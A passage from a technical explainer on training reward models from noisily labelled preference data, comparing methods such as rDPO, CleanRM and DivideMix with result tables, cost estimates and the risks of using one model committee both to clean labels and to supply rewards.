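The same idea could help with version (c), in which every wrong label favours the longer answer. The developer would sort comparisons into two classes, according to whether the longer or the shorter answer is better. Among 500 checked comparisons, about 250 would belong to each class. If the bias affects all comparisons in the second class equally, raters would have mislabelled about 100 of those 250 and none of the others. The corrected loss could then use an error rate of zero for the first class and 40% for the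 second. rDPO cannot do this because it assumes the same rate in both directions. This method is an inference from the mathematics, and it works only if the developer already suspects a length bias and the experts don't share it.

### CleanRM

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of a clean subset to error rates that vary from one example to the next. It trains a reward model on labels for single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because companies can collect those more easily than comparisons. Each response x has two error rates: μ(x), the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν(x), the chance that a bad one gets a good label.

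A small network estimates both rates from the text. For an observed label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the estimates give a recovered label

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

This is the formula that corrects the rewards from a faulty automatic checker, except that each response now has its own rates. To train the estimator, Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest match between two sets of points. A match between a noisy example and a clean one is cheap if the texts are similar and the recovered label is close to the clean label. The estimator adjusts its error rates to lower the total cost. The reward model then trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss. For a response labelled good, this is

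[(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

where ℓ₁ is the loss if the response is good and ℓ₀ is the loss if it is bad. When the two rates are equal, the formula has the same form as rDPO's.

If the rates are correct, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average, but the rates are hard to find. Suppose raters call 60% of one group of responses good, while experts call 80% of similar responses good. The raters could be missing a quarter of the good responses and never calling a bad one good, or they could be misjudging a third of the good responses and a third of the bad ones. The proof that CleanRM finds the true rates needs strong assumptions about how the matching separates good responses from bad ones within each group.

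For the experiments, Pan and colleagues turned the scores in three datasets into good and bad labels. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and reversed some of the others, using a model's predictions to set each label's chance of being reversed. The table shows R² on clean test labels. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for every response scores 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
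|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Forward correction | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Co-teaching | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Trusted-data correction | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| TrainRef (best rival) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one global rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain came from using a separate rate for each response. With a single rate for all responses, CleanRM did about as well as the 2018 trusted-data correction. A clean subset was not enough by itself. On HelpSteer, the eight competing methods that used the clean labels averaged an R² of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for the twelve that did not.

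CleanRM had the lowest squared error on every dataset, but ten of the twenty rivals had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer. The comparison also lacks a reward model trained only on the clean 5%. Such a model might have done well, because all the methods started from a model that had already learned to score responses.

On UltraFeedback, the benefit levelled off at about 60% of the clean subset, or 3% of the training data, so the method needed fewer clean labels than it had. Noise correction also helped more than using a larger model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with CleanRM reached 0.78, compared with 0.67 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no defence.

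Pan and colleagues then trained two policies against the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. A language model judged whether each response was safe, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no defence | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B, TrainRef | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, CleanRM | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
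| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TrainRef | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CleanRM | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The judge counted every refusal as safe, and the paper reports no scores for helpfulness, so part of the improvement could come from policies refusing more often. Training lasted only 20 steps, which the researchers chose partly to avoid overoptimization. The experiment therefore can't show whether the better reward model would withstand longer training.

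The simulated errors probably suit CleanRM, because one model produced them from the text and another predicted them from the text. Real raters also make mistakes when they are tired or careless, and these may not be predictable from the text. Pan and colleagues leave comparisons to future work.

### Keeping examples and discarding their labels

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) discards labels that are probably wrong but keeps their images, which a filter that deletes whole examples would lose. After a short period of ordinary training, the method fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for probably correct labels and one for probably wrong ones. An image keeps its label if it has at least a 50% chance of belonging to the low-loss group. Otherwise, the method replaces the label with a guess based on the average prediction of two networks on altered copies of the image. As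 in Co-teaching, each network sorts the data for the other.

DivideMix also softens the labels it keeps. The network trains on a weighted average of each label and the network's own prediction, where the label's weight is the probability that the label is correct. The method thus combines a filter with robust training, and it repeats the filtering before every pass through the data.

With 80% of CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, ordinary training ended at 26% accuracy and DivideMix at 93%. With 40% of labels changed to similar classes, they ended at 72% and 92%. Having each network sort the other's data contributed little. When a single network sorted its own data, its accuracy was usually within 2 percentage points of that of one network from the pair.

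The results on human labelling errors were just as good. Wei and colleagues found that DivideMix reached 71.1% on CIFAR-100N, compared with 55.5% for ordinary training. On correct labels the two methods were almost equal, at 76.9% and 76.7%, so the gain came from handling noise. *Step-E* (2025) reports a gain of just over 7 points on the same dataset from steadily removing high-loss images during training. DivideMix's larger gain suggests that keeping the images is worthwhile, although the two experiments had different set-ups.

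Medical images gave the opposite result. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robust methods on two sets of retinal photographs and one set of chest X-rays, all with naturally occurring label errors. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

| Method | DRTiD (retina) | Kaggle DR+ (retina) | CheXpert (chest) |
|---|---|---|---|
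| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| Robust loss alone | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| DivideMix | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| DivideMix, modified | 50.7% | 63.1% | 35.0% |
| DISC | 45.2% | 54.0% | 31.4% |
| DISC, modified | 57.2% | 68.5% | 40.7% |

DISC, a similar method, also replaces suspicious labels. Both methods did worse than ordinary training, probably because some diagnoses are much rarer than others, so even correct labels for the rare ones have high losses. This problem doesn't arise with CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. In a related test on skin lesions, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two classes early in training and never recognised either class.

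The modified versions add label smoothing at the start, a robust loss on the labels that the filter keeps, and a separate threshold for each class. Ma and colleagues introduced all three changes together, so their results don't show which one helped. The modified DISC beat every other method, but it was only 0.3 to 2.6 points ahead of the robust loss alone, which gave most of the benefit on these datasets without any filter.

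Preference data probably resemble the medical images more than CIFAR-10, since some kinds of prompt are rare. Guessing new labels is also less useful for comparisons. Suppose a reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of p, and the developer blends the label with that prediction as DivideMix does. The force on the margin is then

w + (1 − w)p − p = w(1 − p)

which is the ordinary force multiplied by w. Blending therefore does the same as down-weighting, and a comparison with no label at all (w = 0) teaches the model nothing. DivideMix gets extra information from a second network and from cropped or mirrored copies of each image. A developer could try paraphrased responses instead, but a paraphrase can change which response is better.

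### What each step costs

Suppose raters charge 50 cents per comparison, or $5,000 for 10,000, and experts charge $5 per comparison. The price for a language-model judge is based on GPT-4o, which cost $350 for the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic-HH.

| Step | Extra cost | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Show raters 5% of the comparisons twice | $250 | A record of who labelled what |
| Two more labels for each comparison | $10,000 | Raters who make different mistakes |
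| Expert checks of 500 comparisons | $2,500 | Experts who don't share the raters' biases |
| One language-model judge | about $22 | A judge that is accurate on these prompts |
| Votes by six reward models | 120,000 scores | Reward models with different errors |
| Noise-corrected loss | almost nothing | A current noise rate |
| Ensemble of five during policy training | five scores per response | A KL penalty as well |

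The filter from the start of this example discards 2,000 comparisons, which cost $1,000 to collect. It is still worth using if the errors are random, because the developer would need 18,000 unfiltered comparisons to get the same value, and the additional 8,000 would cost $4,000. The bound also suggests that paying for extra labels on the same comparisons is a poor use of money. Adding two labels to each of the 10,000 comparisons and taking the majority would cost $10,000 and make them worth about 6,300 clean ones. The same money would buy 20,000 new comparisons with one label each, which would make the whole dataset worth 10,800 clean ones. Repeated labels are mainly useful for measuring how accurate the raters are.

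A noise-corrected loss takes little compute, but the estimate it needs may cost thousands of dollars in expert time. The developer can also use the experts' labels to test the filter and evaluate the final reward model, as long as each test uses labels that were not used in training.

Methods that train two networks usually need only modest extra computation. On CIFAR-10, DivideMix took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 4.3 hours for a successor to Co-teaching.

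### One committee for cleaning and reward

A developer who has already trained a committee of reward models may want to use it to clean the comparisons and then to score the policy's responses. This makes the most sense when the members make independent mistakes. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) gives two conditions for a majority vote to beat each of its members: the members' mistakes are independent, and every member is right more than half the time.

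Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of comparisons, independently. A majority filter, which removes a label when at least two models oppose it, catches 90% of wrong labels and deletes 10% of correct ones. A consensus filter, which requires all three to oppose the label, catches only 51% of wrong labels but deletes less than 1% of correct ones. In version (a), the majority filter leaves data worth about 6,600 clean comparisons, and the consensus filter about 5,400. Using a robust loss afterwards is therefore not a reason to choose the consensus filter, although that filter keeps more data, which matters when examples are scarce, as noted in the 2011 paper.

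Using the same committee both to clean the labels and to supply the reward is much riskier when its members share mistakes, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the better answer includes a necessary warning, but every member scores the answer without it higher. Raters label 80% of the comparisons correctly, and the committee flags those 800 labels and keeps the 200 wrong ones. If the committee then supplies the reward, the policy learns to leave out warnings, and the members' scores show no disagreement that could alert the developer.

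Training a new reward model on the cleaned data would not solve this, because all the remaining labels on those comparisons are wrong and the new model would learn the committee's mistake from them. Reward models with different pretraining would help only if some of their training data had not passed through the same filter.

A developer who trusts the committee enough to overrule raters could use its scores as the reward and skip the comparisons. The comparisons are most valuable where raters know something the committee lacks, and a filter based on the committee's scores removes exactly those labels. However, a single reward model trained on the filtered comparisons takes less compute to run than six, and it can learn what matters for the developer's own prompts.

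As a practical compromise, the developer can have experts check some of the labels that the committee flags for removal, grouped by type of prompt. If the experts agree with the raters on medical questions but with the committee on programming, the developer can apply the filter to programming only. The medical comparisons would keep their original labels, and a robust loss could limit the effect of ordinary errors among them.
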